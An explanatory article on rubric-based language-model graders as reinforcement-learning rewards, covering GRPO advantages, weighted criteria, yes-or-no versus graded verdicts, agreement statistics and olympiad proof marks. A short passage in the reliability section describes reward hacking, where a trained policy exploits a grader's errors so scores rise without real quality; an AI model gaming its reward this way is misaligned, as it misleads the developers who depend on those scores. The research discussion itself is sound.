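# Language-model graders as rewards in reinforcement learning: scoring partly successful open-ended outputs

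## Background: how a model's grade becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning with language-model graders, one language model scores the outputs of another, and the scores serve as rewards that guide its training. Developers use this method for tasks on which no program can tell a good output from a bad one, such as medical advice, research reports, essays, and mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Most outputs on these tasks are partly right. An answer about a drug interaction may give the correct warning but omit any alternative. A proof may establish the main lemma but get the last case wrong. The grader therefore has to score degrees of success, and some rule has to combine its findings into a single number, because the usual training algorithms accept only one number per output.

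### Policies, rewards and the training step

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt, it produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The *reward* is a number assigned to the finished response. A reinforcement-learning step samples several responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of high-reward responses become more probable and those of low-reward responses less probable. The policy learns only from its own responses and their rewards, not from example answers, so the quality of the rewards matters a great deal.

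In arithmetic and programming, an ordinary program can supply the rewards. It compares the final number with the known answer, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to it, arguing that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer. These checks are sometimes wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes tasks that scored zero on all four attempts because the reference solution and the checking program contained the same mistake, so the program rejected every correct answer. Still, an engineer can locate such a mistake by substituting the expected answer back into the original problem.

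*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties shared by many open-ended tasks, such as writing advice, reports and essays: no automatic check of overall quality exists, a response must satisfy several requirements at once, and many different responses are valid. A program that looks for overlap with one reference answer will mark down a good answer that is worded differently. For years the standard substitute was a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. It works in any domain where people can choose, but each choice reduces every aspect of quality to one bit, and Wolfe notes that such models can rely on incidental features such as length and formatting. Written criteria for a language-model grader state the aspects of quality explicitly.

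Much of the work on such graders uses one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of *G* responses and obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then computes for each response an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

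A response that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes every token in it more probable. If it scores below the average, the advantage is negative and its tokens become less probable. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish the sentences that earned the score from the rest. To keep each update small, the algorithm clips changes in a token's probability beyond a set range and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. The older algorithm PPO needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average as that estimate, which saves memory but also makes the effect of a reward depend on the other scores in the group. A score of 0.6 gives a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.4 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.8.

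A group with identical rewards therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from. Every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero. If sixteen responses to a hard problem all score 0, their advantages are all 0, and the computation used to sample them is wasted, apart from the mild effect of the drift penalty. This is one practical argument for partial credit, a reward between the lowest and the highest, which can separate responses that a pass-or-fail check would score the same.

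*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because the rewards vary little there. With pass-or-fail rewards and sixteen responses, a lone success gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Some developers skip the division and use only the difference from the mean.

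### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging a response, usually with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three levels of detail from educational testing. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a proposition that is true or false of the response. Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then used them as training rewards in medicine and science, and many later papers start from its formula.

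A strong language model, given a reference answer, wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. Each item has one of four labels. *Essential* items are critical facts or safety checks, *important* items cover key reasoning and completeness, *optional* items are welcome extras, and *pitfalls* are common mistakes. One published rubric concerns a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. The textbook formula gives 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but the prudent dose over the first four hours is about 150 mEq. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the prudent dose, 4 for explaining why the correction should be partial, and fewer for the working, the patient's data and the interpretation. These add up to 22 points, and a pitfall deducts one.

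A grader then decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. Write $c_j$ for that verdict, 1 or 0, and $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$. The reward of response $\hat{y}$ to prompt $x$ is the normalised weighted sum:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, however long the rubric. If the rubric has a single criterion, of weight 1, and the verdict comes from comparing the response with a known answer, the formula becomes the pass-or-fail reward used for arithmetic and code. Verdicts can also be scores on a scale. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that write research reports, has the grader score each criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and takes the weighted mean. That mean makes up half of the final reward,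 and separate scores for format, citations and search make up the rest.

Gunjal and colleagues call this method *explicit aggregation*. The grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and a weighted sum combines the verdicts into a score. In their alternative, *implicit aggregation*, the grader receives the whole rubric with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales. Explicit aggregation lets anyone check which criteria a response lost marks on. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the grader has to give many more verdicts, around 120 per prompt for sixteen responses and a rubric of average length. Implicit aggregation doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria, but it did better overall in their experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle.

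The reward for a nearly empty response depends on how the rubric scores pitfalls, the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. The instructions for writing rubrics gave pitfalls weights of −1 or −2. For explicit aggregation in training, however, the researchers replaced all the weights with fixed values per label (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, 0.9 for pitfalls) and gave credit for avoiding each pitfall. A response with hardly any content avoids most mistakes, so it earns that credit. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead subtracts the weight of each mistake and includes only positive weights in the denominator, so an empty response scores zero and a harmful one can score below zero.

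Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with implicit rubric rewards scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one whose grader gave a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini favours. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is much harder to explain that way. In their ablations, they found no benefit from weighting the criteria. On a held-out part of HealthBench, rubrics with only the essential items gave 34.9%, full rubrics 37.2%, and rubrics without importance labels 38.8%.

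The method spread quickly, partly because it is cheap to try. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run of 50 training steps whose grading cost about $12. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists DR Tulu and Step-Audio-R1.5 among the systems trained with GRPO. DR Tulu is a research agent whose rubrics change during training, and Step-Audio-R1.5 is an audio model whose criteria are acoustic. Developers of large general-purpose models also combine both kinds of reward in one run, where programs score reasoning problems and a grader that reads a rubric scores everything else.

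### An example: warfarin and ibuprofen

In an invented example, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The rubric has five criteria, the policy has produced four answers, and the verdicts in the table are correct.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B | C | D |
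|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding | essential | 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Advises asking the prescriber | essential | 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Names a safer painkiller | important | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Suggests non-drug measures | optional | 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Is clearly laid out | optional | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 15 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
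| **Advantage** | | | +1.30 | −0.36 | +0.47 | −1.40 |

The mean reward is 0.52. The standard deviation is 0.32 if we divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The other common convention is to divide by the number of responses minus one, which would shrink all four advantages by the same factor (A's to 1.12) without changing their order.

Because the weighted sum gives partial credit, it ranks all four answers. A rule that required every criterion would fail all four, so every reward would be 0 and the group would contribute nothing to training. A rule that checked only for the bleeding warning would give both A and B a reward of +1, although A is plainly the better answer.

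The resulting ranking may still be poor. Answer C never mentions bleeding, yet it receives a positive advantage because it earns 10 points for advice to ask the prescriber, a safer painkiller, non-drug measures and a tidy layout. Answer B, which does give the warning, receives a negative advantage. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues wrote for their rubric generator state that a response without an essential item is "invalid", but under a weighted sum the response loses only that item's weight. Rules such as gates and tiers are meant to enforce the requirement for essential items. Gates set the reward to zero or near zero when an essential criterion fails, and tiers reserve a band of reward for each stage of success.

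### Four meanings of "reliable"

We have assumed so far that the grader's verdicts are correct. In papers about graders, "reliable" can mean any of four things, and a grader can be reliable in one sense but not the others.

The most familiar measure of a grader is its agreement with experts. Suppose physicians read 100 answers to the warfarin question and find that 80 warn of bleeding and 20 do not. The grader passes 76 of the 80 and wrongly passes 10 of the other 20. Its *true positive rate*, the share of satisfactory answers that it passes, is 76/80, or 95%. Its *true negative rate*, the share of unsatisfactory answers that it fails, is 10/20, or 50%. Raw agreement is 86%, only 6 percentage points higher than if the grader had passed every answer.

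Two other statistics guard against that illusion. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and physicians each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportions of yes and no. The physicians pass 80% and the grader 86%, so $p_e = 0.80 \times 0.86 + 0.20 \times 0.14 = 0.716$, and kappa is 0.51. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for yes and no, so it weights both verdicts equally, however rare one is. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of answers on which the grader and physicians both gave it, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the physicians did. This is 152/166, or 0.92, for yes and 20/34, or 0.59, for no, so the macro-F1 is 0.75. The grader that passes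 everything has a kappa of 0 and a macro-F1 of 0.44. The true negative rate is especially important in training because every false pass on this criterion gives 5 points to an answer that leaves out the danger.

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it reads the same response. Language models usually sample their output, so their verdicts can vary. If the grader missed the warning in answer B on a second reading, B's reward would fall from 0.40 to 0.07, the same as D's. A repeatable grader can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

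GRPO depends most directly on the third property, the ability to tell the responses in a group apart. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any amount that every response receives. If all four warfarin answers had been clearly laid out, the layout criterion would have raised every reward by at most 1/15 without distinguishing between the answers. Tian and colleagues observe this during training, as policies learn to satisfy some criteria every time and those criteria stop distinguishing between responses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) identifies another limitation in scoring each response separately with a single number, and has the grader compare responses in pairs instead. GRPO also uses the size of the differences between rewards, as well as their order. In *R3* (2025), a study of graders that accept any rubric, GRPO generally did worse than a method that learns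 only from which of two responses is better. The researchers suspect poorly calibrated scores, though they did not isolate that cause.

A test by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to measuring this ability. They took about 3,000 answers approved by clinicians, had a model degrade each one, and counted how often a grader scored the original higher. Access to the rubric helped graders of every size, and the small ones most. But the degraded answers were deliberately made worse, and two samples from the same policy may differ far less. When the researchers used different graders for training, the benefit of implicit rubric grading over a bare rating was uneven. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the policy scored 26.7% with implicit rubric grading and 22.0% with a bare rating. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

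The last consideration is resistance to optimisation. Experts usually check a grader on outputs that have not been optimised against it, but training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it overrates by mistake. When the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, researchers call this *reward hacking*. They look for it with a reference grader, a stronger or independent model that is not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with weak graders produced gains in medicine and science that a stronger panel of reference graders did not confirm.

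## Scoring one criterion: yes or no, or by degrees

A grader can mark each criterion yes or no, or give it a level or a score. Yes-or-no marking avoids intermediate verdicts, on which people and graders agree least, but policies trained on finer scores have often done slightly better than those trained on yes or no.

### What the grader reads and returns

In a common arrangement, the grader handles one criterion per call. It reads the conversation, including the response, and the criterion, then returns a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this arrangement, and its prompt includes rules for several awkward cases. If a criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them. If it lists examples after words such as "including", the response may give other examples instead. If it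 describes a mistake, the grader reports whether the mistake is present, and the criterion's negative weight turns a "true" into a penalty.

Under the rule for criteria with several parts, an answer that meets only some of them gets no credit. Suppose a criterion in the warfarin rubric asked for a warning of serious bleeding and two signs to watch for. An answer with the warning and only one sign would get "false", the same as an answer that never mentioned bleeding.

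A graded format can separate the two. In the rating version of Zhang and colleagues' prompt, the grader returns a whole number from 0 to 10, where 1 to 9 mean partial satisfaction, and must name what is missing whenever the score is below 10. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a scale from 0 to 4, and DR Tulu uses three levels. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, also uses three levels. Its grader returns "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The middle level applies when some elements are present but incomplete, lack depth or miss important aspects, so a passing mention and a nearly complete treatment can both earn 0.5.

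A grader can also reach a yes-or-no verdict by listing faults. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and took ten criteria for each plan from a published paper. Their grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it lists which of seven general guidelines, on matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws, justification and cost, the relevant part of the plan breaks. The plan meets a criterion only if that part breaks none of them. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for a wrong format, so a plan can earn partial credit overall but not on a single criterion. In early trials, the researchers found that this procedure gave better-grounded scores than asking directly for a yes or no or for a number.

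The wording of a criterion also affects how well the grader agrees with human annotators. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples in brackets to their criteria, macro-F1 between the grader and human annotators on one agent's reports rose from 0.733 to 0.760. It fell to 0.564 when a language model rewrote each criterion as a sentence of about 100 words with extra qualifiers and examples. They attribute the fall to shifts in meaning and emphasis. A longer criterion also tends to contain more conditions, so there are more ways for a response to meet it only in part.

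### Agreement with people at two levels and at three

Sharma and colleagues used one benchmark to compare how well language-model graders agree with people when each criterion is scored at two levels or at three. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. Commercial research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity each answered every question, and nine annotators judged the resulting 303 reports. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with the annotators, macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

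The comparison cannot support the second half of that conclusion. Sharma and colleagues obtained the two-level verdicts by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", so the result does not show how graders would answer a plain yes-or-no question. Merging can never lower raw agreement, because verdicts that matched before still match and disagreements between the two lower levels disappear.

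Random guessing also earns a lower macro-F1 when there are more classes. If a grader draws its verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the annotators, its F1 for each class equals that class's share of the verdicts. Its macro-F1 is therefore $1/K$ with $K$ classes, or 0.50 for two levels and 0.33 for three. If we rescale the published figures so that this random grader scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the two-level results run from 0.43 to 0.52 and the three-level results from 0.29 to 0.35. The average gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.14, so most of it remains.

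The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well graders recognise partial success. Merging the two lower levels leaves the "satisfied" verdicts untouched, so their F1 is the same in both comparisons. Write $M_2$ and $M_3$ for the two-level and three-level macro-F1, $F_N$ for the F1 of "not satisfied", and $F_N'$ for its F1 after the merge. If the annotators' labels went through the same merge, the F1 of "partially satisfied" is

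$$F_P = 3M_3 - 2M_2 + (F_N' - F_N)$$

Across the nine pairings of grader and agent, $3M_3 - 2M_2$ lies between 0.10 and 0.23. The term in brackets is unknown, but merging usually makes a class easier to agree on. If the term adds 0.1, $F_P$ lies between about 0.20 and 0.33.

For comparison, the agents' average scores fell by 0.06 to 0.08 when half marks became zeros, so partial verdicts carried roughly 12 to 16% of the weight, ignoring criteria with negative weights. A random grader that used the middle verdict as often as the annotators would have an F1 of about that size. On this estimate, graders and annotators agree about which criteria a report partly meets only a little more than chance would produce. Disagreement was somewhat more frequent for criteria about citations and synthesis of information, where adequacy is a matter of degree, and less frequent for mandatory criteria.

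An unreliable middle verdict does not necessarily make the score worse. The table below shows 100 invented verdicts, chosen to give macro-F1 figures similar to the published ones.

| Annotator's verdict | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partial | Grader: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| Partially satisfied | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Not satisfied | 6 | 5 | 16 |

The grader matches only 4 of the annotator's 18 partial verdicts. The statistics describe the damage very differently.

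| Measure | Three levels | Two levels, after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 62% | 72% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Kappa with half weight for one-step misses | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Ordinary kappa treats a miss from "satisfied" to "partial" as seriously as one from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". The last row uses *weighted kappa*, which counts a one-step miss as half an error, just as the score does. By that measure, the three-level verdicts are as good as the merged ones. They are also slightly closer to the annotator's scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average error of 0.255, against 0.28 after merging. Sharma and colleagues report neither kappa nor the counts behind their macro-F1, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the real verdicts behave this way.

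StepFun observed the same weakness and removed the middle level from its reward. Its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that writes research reports. StepFun first rewarded each criterion with 1, 0.5 or 0, and found less agreement on "partially satisfied" than on the other verdicts, both among strong graders and between graders and human experts. Its account of the decision gives no figures. To stop the policy from earning half marks for weak work, StepFun then resolved every partial verdict against it. A partial verdict now counts as 0 if the criterion describes something wanted, and as 1, with the full penalty, if it describes something unwanted.

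This mapping is stricter than the merge in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, where a partly committed mistake becomes "not satisfied" and loses no points. But it also gives a vague attempt the same score as no attempt. If some of the sampled answers to the warfarin question warn vaguely of "interactions" and the rest do not warn at all, a criterion about bleeding scores them all 0 and doesn't encourage the vague warnings. This matters most in GRPO, where the policy learns only from reward differences within a group. StepFun used PPO, whose separate estimate of the expected reward usually lets the policy learn something even when every response scores the same.

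### Where "yes" begins

Without a middle verdict, the grader still has to decide how much of a criterion a response must meet to earn a "yes". A human reader may set a different threshold, so the two can still disagree about partial success.

Goel and colleagues encountered this when they compared graders with people. They recruited 25 machine-learning specialists and had three of them assess two plans for each of 100 research goals, one from the trained policy and one from the model before training. The researchers then compared the experts' majority label for each criterion with the verdicts of Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking. The graders agreed with 89 to 98% of the "not met" labels but with only 22 to 49% of the "met" labels. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.25.

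By majority label, the experts marked about four in five criteria as met, so a grader that passed everything would have matched their labels about 80% of the time. The three graders matched them between 39 and 59% of the time. Goel and colleagues think that people and graders probably interpret partial fulfilment differently. The experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The grading procedure rejects a criterion if the plan breaks any of seven guidelines, including one against excessive cost. The same plan can therefore meet a criterion under one standard and fail it under the other, even if neither the expert nor the grader misread the plan. Yes-or-no labels cannot distinguish this difference in standards from error. Labels with a middle level would have shown how many of the disputed criteria the experts considered only partly met.

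A strict grader may still provide a useful reward, because GRPO ignores any amount that all responses lose equally. The researchers tested a looser standard by training a 4-billion-parameter policy with a grader that checked only whether the plan addressed each criterion. By Claude 4 Sonnet's grading, this policy's plans met 19.8% of the validation criteria, compared with 29.7% for the policy trained under the stricter procedure. This test favoured the strictly trained policy, because Claude applied the same seven guidelines used in that policy's training. But when graders compared the two policies' plans directly, following the guidelines written for the human experts, they still preferred the strictly trained policy in 69% of cases.

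In the main experiment, the training grader was a frozen copy of the initial policy, a 30-billion-parameter model. The experts still preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of their annotations. A grader can therefore move a policy toward outputs that experts prefer without matching their labels on every criterion.

### Training on ratings

Zhang and colleagues studied this separation between accurate verdicts and useful rewards by changing how the grader responds and keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Each policy learned from either about 17,000 medical questions or about 16,000 science questions, which Gunjal and colleagues had assembled. The training grader was either the weak Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. Combining the two policies, two subjects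 and two graders gave eight settings.

After training, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each policy on two test sets, one of held-out questions from the same source and one from elsewhere. The outside set for medicine was HealthBench, and for science it was ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions whose rubrics come from survey articles. This setup gives 16 comparisons between any two ways of grading. Each cell in the table shows the test score after training on true-or-false verdicts, followed by the score after training on ratings from 0 to 10.

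| Policy | Training grader | HealthBench | Held-out medicine | ResearchQA | Held-out science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 / 0.139 | 0.266 / 0.255 | 0.371 / 0.400 | 0.302 / 0.333 |
| 1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 / 0.164 | 0.280 / 0.285 | 0.383 / 0.402 | 0.334 / 0.349 |
| 1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 / 0.252 | 0.313 / 0.315 | 0.558 / 0.555 | 0.516 / 0.505 |
| 1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 / 0.269 | 0.321 / 0.326 | 0.557 / 0.589 | 0.522 / 0.520 |

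Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the training grader, but in only three of eight with the weaker grader. The average gain was 0.011 with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.0035 with the weaker grader.

The researchers explain the advantage by how finely the rewards separate the responses in a group. Their *tie rate* is the share of response pairs in a group with exactly equal rewards, averaged over groups. In their example, six of eight responses have a reward of 0.8, and the other two have 0.6 and 0. The six responses at 0.8 form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so this group's tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of +0.47, although some may well be better than others. The responses at 0.6 and 0 get −0.28 and −2.56. A second measure counts only groups in which all the rewards are equal, so it excludes this one.

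With true-or-false verdicts, 26 to 38% of pairs tied, and 3 to 8% of groups had uniform rewards. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. Ratings can separate two responses that would both have been judged "false", for example by giving one a 7 and the other a 5.

However, another result from the same study suggests that ties are only part of the explanation. In one setting, with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-OSS-20B and medical questions, the researchers had the grader return only true or false, without an explanation. The tie rate rose from 35 to 69%, and the share of uniform groups from 6 to 39%. Yet the trained policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on the held-out questions, practically the same as with explanations (0.261 and 0.321). The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of one training run and the scores from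 repeated runs, so the two can only be compared loosely. Still, if ties were the main obstacle, losing another third of the groups should have lowered the scores at least slightly.

The effect of ratings on accuracy varied by grader. To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues collected responses during training and had GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judge them again. They took the three models' majority vote as the correct answer for true-or-false verdicts and their average score as the correct answer for ratings. Ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings with the weaker grader, but lowered it in all four with GPT-OSS-20B, the grader whose ratings trained policies best. In seven of eight settings, the grader's explanation also supported its judgment less often when it gave ratings.

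When the researchers judged every response five times and also tried stricter and more permissive instructions, the ratings varied less than the true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. This makes ratings look more stable, but the two formats aren't directly comparable. A rating that moves from 6 to 7 loses 0.1 points of agreement, while a verdict that flips from true to false loses a whole point. The accuracy measure can work against ratings for the same reason. If the reference models give a response 10 and the grader gives it 7, the rating loses 0.3 points, whereas a "true" verdict would have lost nothing.

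The evidence for ratings is suggestive but weak. The difference between the two formats exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations in only five of the 16 comparisons, and ratings did better in four of those five. A fair coin would produce at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time, and these comparisons are less independent than coin tosses because every trained policy appears in two of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better in three of four comparisons, but these figures are each run's best validation score, reported without a measure of spread.

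The study uses no human labels. GPT-OSS-120B graded the tests, supplied one of the three votes on the correct verdicts and checked the explanations. It also belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, the grader with which ratings did best. A rating conveys a grader's preferences in more detail than a yes or no, so part of the advantage of ratings could come from preferences that the two models share. The verdicts in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* come from people, but its researchers trained no policy on them. The two results can both be right, because people and graders may agree poorly on which responses deserve a half mark even if half marks, summed over many criteria, still rank the responses somewhat better than a yes or no would.

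### Explaining before or after the verdict

Language models write from left to right, so whatever a grader writes first can influence the rest. An explanation written before the verdict may make the verdict better or worse, while one written afterward can only justify it.

Zhang and colleagues compared a bare verdict with verdicts given before or after an explanation, using true-or-false grading throughout. Training on verdicts followed by explanations gave the best test score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. These included all eight comparisons with the weaker grader, but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. With the weaker grader, for example, this order raised the smaller policy's ResearchQA score from 0.371 to 0.414 and its held-out science score from 0.302 to 0.346.

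The researchers suggest that a weak grader may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. If that were the only cause, a bare verdict should work as well as a verdict followed by an explanation, because neither has an explanation before it. Yet with the weaker grader, bare verdicts beat explanation-first grading in four comparisons, lost in three and tied in one. Perhaps a grader decides more carefully when it has been told to justify its verdict afterwards, but the study does not test this. Results for the 7-billion-parameter policy were also mixed. Putting the verdict first raised its score in three of four comparisons, by less than 0.01 each time, but in the fourth it lowered the held-out medical score from 0.533 to 0.498.

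The grader was also more lenient when it gave its verdict before its explanation, passing more of both the satisfactory and the unsatisfactory responses. In seven of eight settings, its explanations supported its verdicts more often in this order, though one would expect that if they were written to fit a decision already made. Verdicts given without an explanation were the most repeatable.

Goel and colleagues made a different recommendation. They found that models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient, and that having the grader list a plan's weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its verdicts much closer to those of Claude 4 Sonnet. In both studies, grading was stricter when the grader gave criticism before its verdict. But Goel and colleagues asked for weaknesses rather than a neutral explanation, and they measured agreement with a stronger grader.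 Zhang and colleagues measured how good the trained policy was, and found that a stricter grader did not reliably produce a better one.

### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once

The grader needs far fewer calls if it returns all its verdicts on a response together. Zhang and colleagues call this batching and found that it usually made results worse. Policies trained on batched verdicts scored higher in only six of 16 comparisons. Accuracy fell and repeated calls agreed less often, each in seven of eight settings.

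Batching did most of its damage with the weaker grader. On science questions, it raised that grader's tie rate from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. For the second policy, a third of all groups had uniform rewards, compared with 3% under separate calls. That policy's held-out science score fell from 0.516 to 0.494, while the other's rose slightly, from 0.302 to 0.306. With GPT-OSS-20B, the tie rate hardly changed in three of four settings, and the 7-billion-parameter policy did better with batching on two test sets and worse on the other two.

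Batching also made the weaker grader's verdicts depend on a criterion's place in the list. The researchers divided each rubric into fifths and compared how often the grader answered "true" with and without batching. Batching raised this rate in every fifth, but much more in the early and middle parts than near the end. If a rubric lists its essential criteria first, this leniency affects them more than the minor points at the bottom. GPT-OSS-20B showed only small shifts.

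Under implicit aggregation, the grader returns only one number for the whole rubric. Zhang and colleagues used this method to choose among responses from policies that they did not train further. The grader scored each response from 0 to 100, and they kept the one with the highest score. On 400 medical and science questions, the chosen response beat a single sample in all 32 combinations of policy, grader, subject and number of candidates. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty. GPT-OSS-120B gave the final scores, rating each criterion separately. A grader can therefore find a good response in a large set using only overall scores, though this is easier than ranking eight similar responses correctly.

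In another experiment, the grader used the rubric to pick one to three general hints, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. A second call, without the rubric, turned the hints into concrete advice, which the policy used to revise its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

Scores for unfinished responses were less reliable. The grader estimated, line by line, how likely each partial answer was to become a good one, and the policy continued only from the most promising. This guidance raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical questions from 52.2 to as much as 66.0, but lowered its score on science questions from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8.

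## Part marks for proofs: graders checked against experts

Mathematical proofs allow a more direct test of partial credit than most open-ended writing, because experts can mark them by degrees and mostly agree on the marks. Proofs in ordinary prose are still free-form text. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no step in common, and many problems have no final answer for a program to check. Examiners at mathematical olympiads, which are contests for school students, routinely give part marks to unfinished or flawed proofs. Researchers can use those marks to measure how far a grader misjudges partial success, which they could not do with the yes-or-no labels that Goel and colleagues collected.

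### The 0 to 7 scale

Olympiad examiners give each proof a whole-number mark from 0 to 7. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) defines the marks for its grader as follows.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No progress |
| 1 | A trace of understanding |
| 2 | Minor progress |
| 3 | Partial progress |
| 4 | Substantial progress |
| 5 | One small flaw |
| 6 | Negligible issues |
| 7 | Perfect |

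Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) spaced the marks less evenly in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Their guideline for experts had four ratings: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for anything worse. The experts could also use the marks in between.

A marking scheme is written for one specific problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and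 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. A proof that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5. Quoting theorems or working through examples earns no points.

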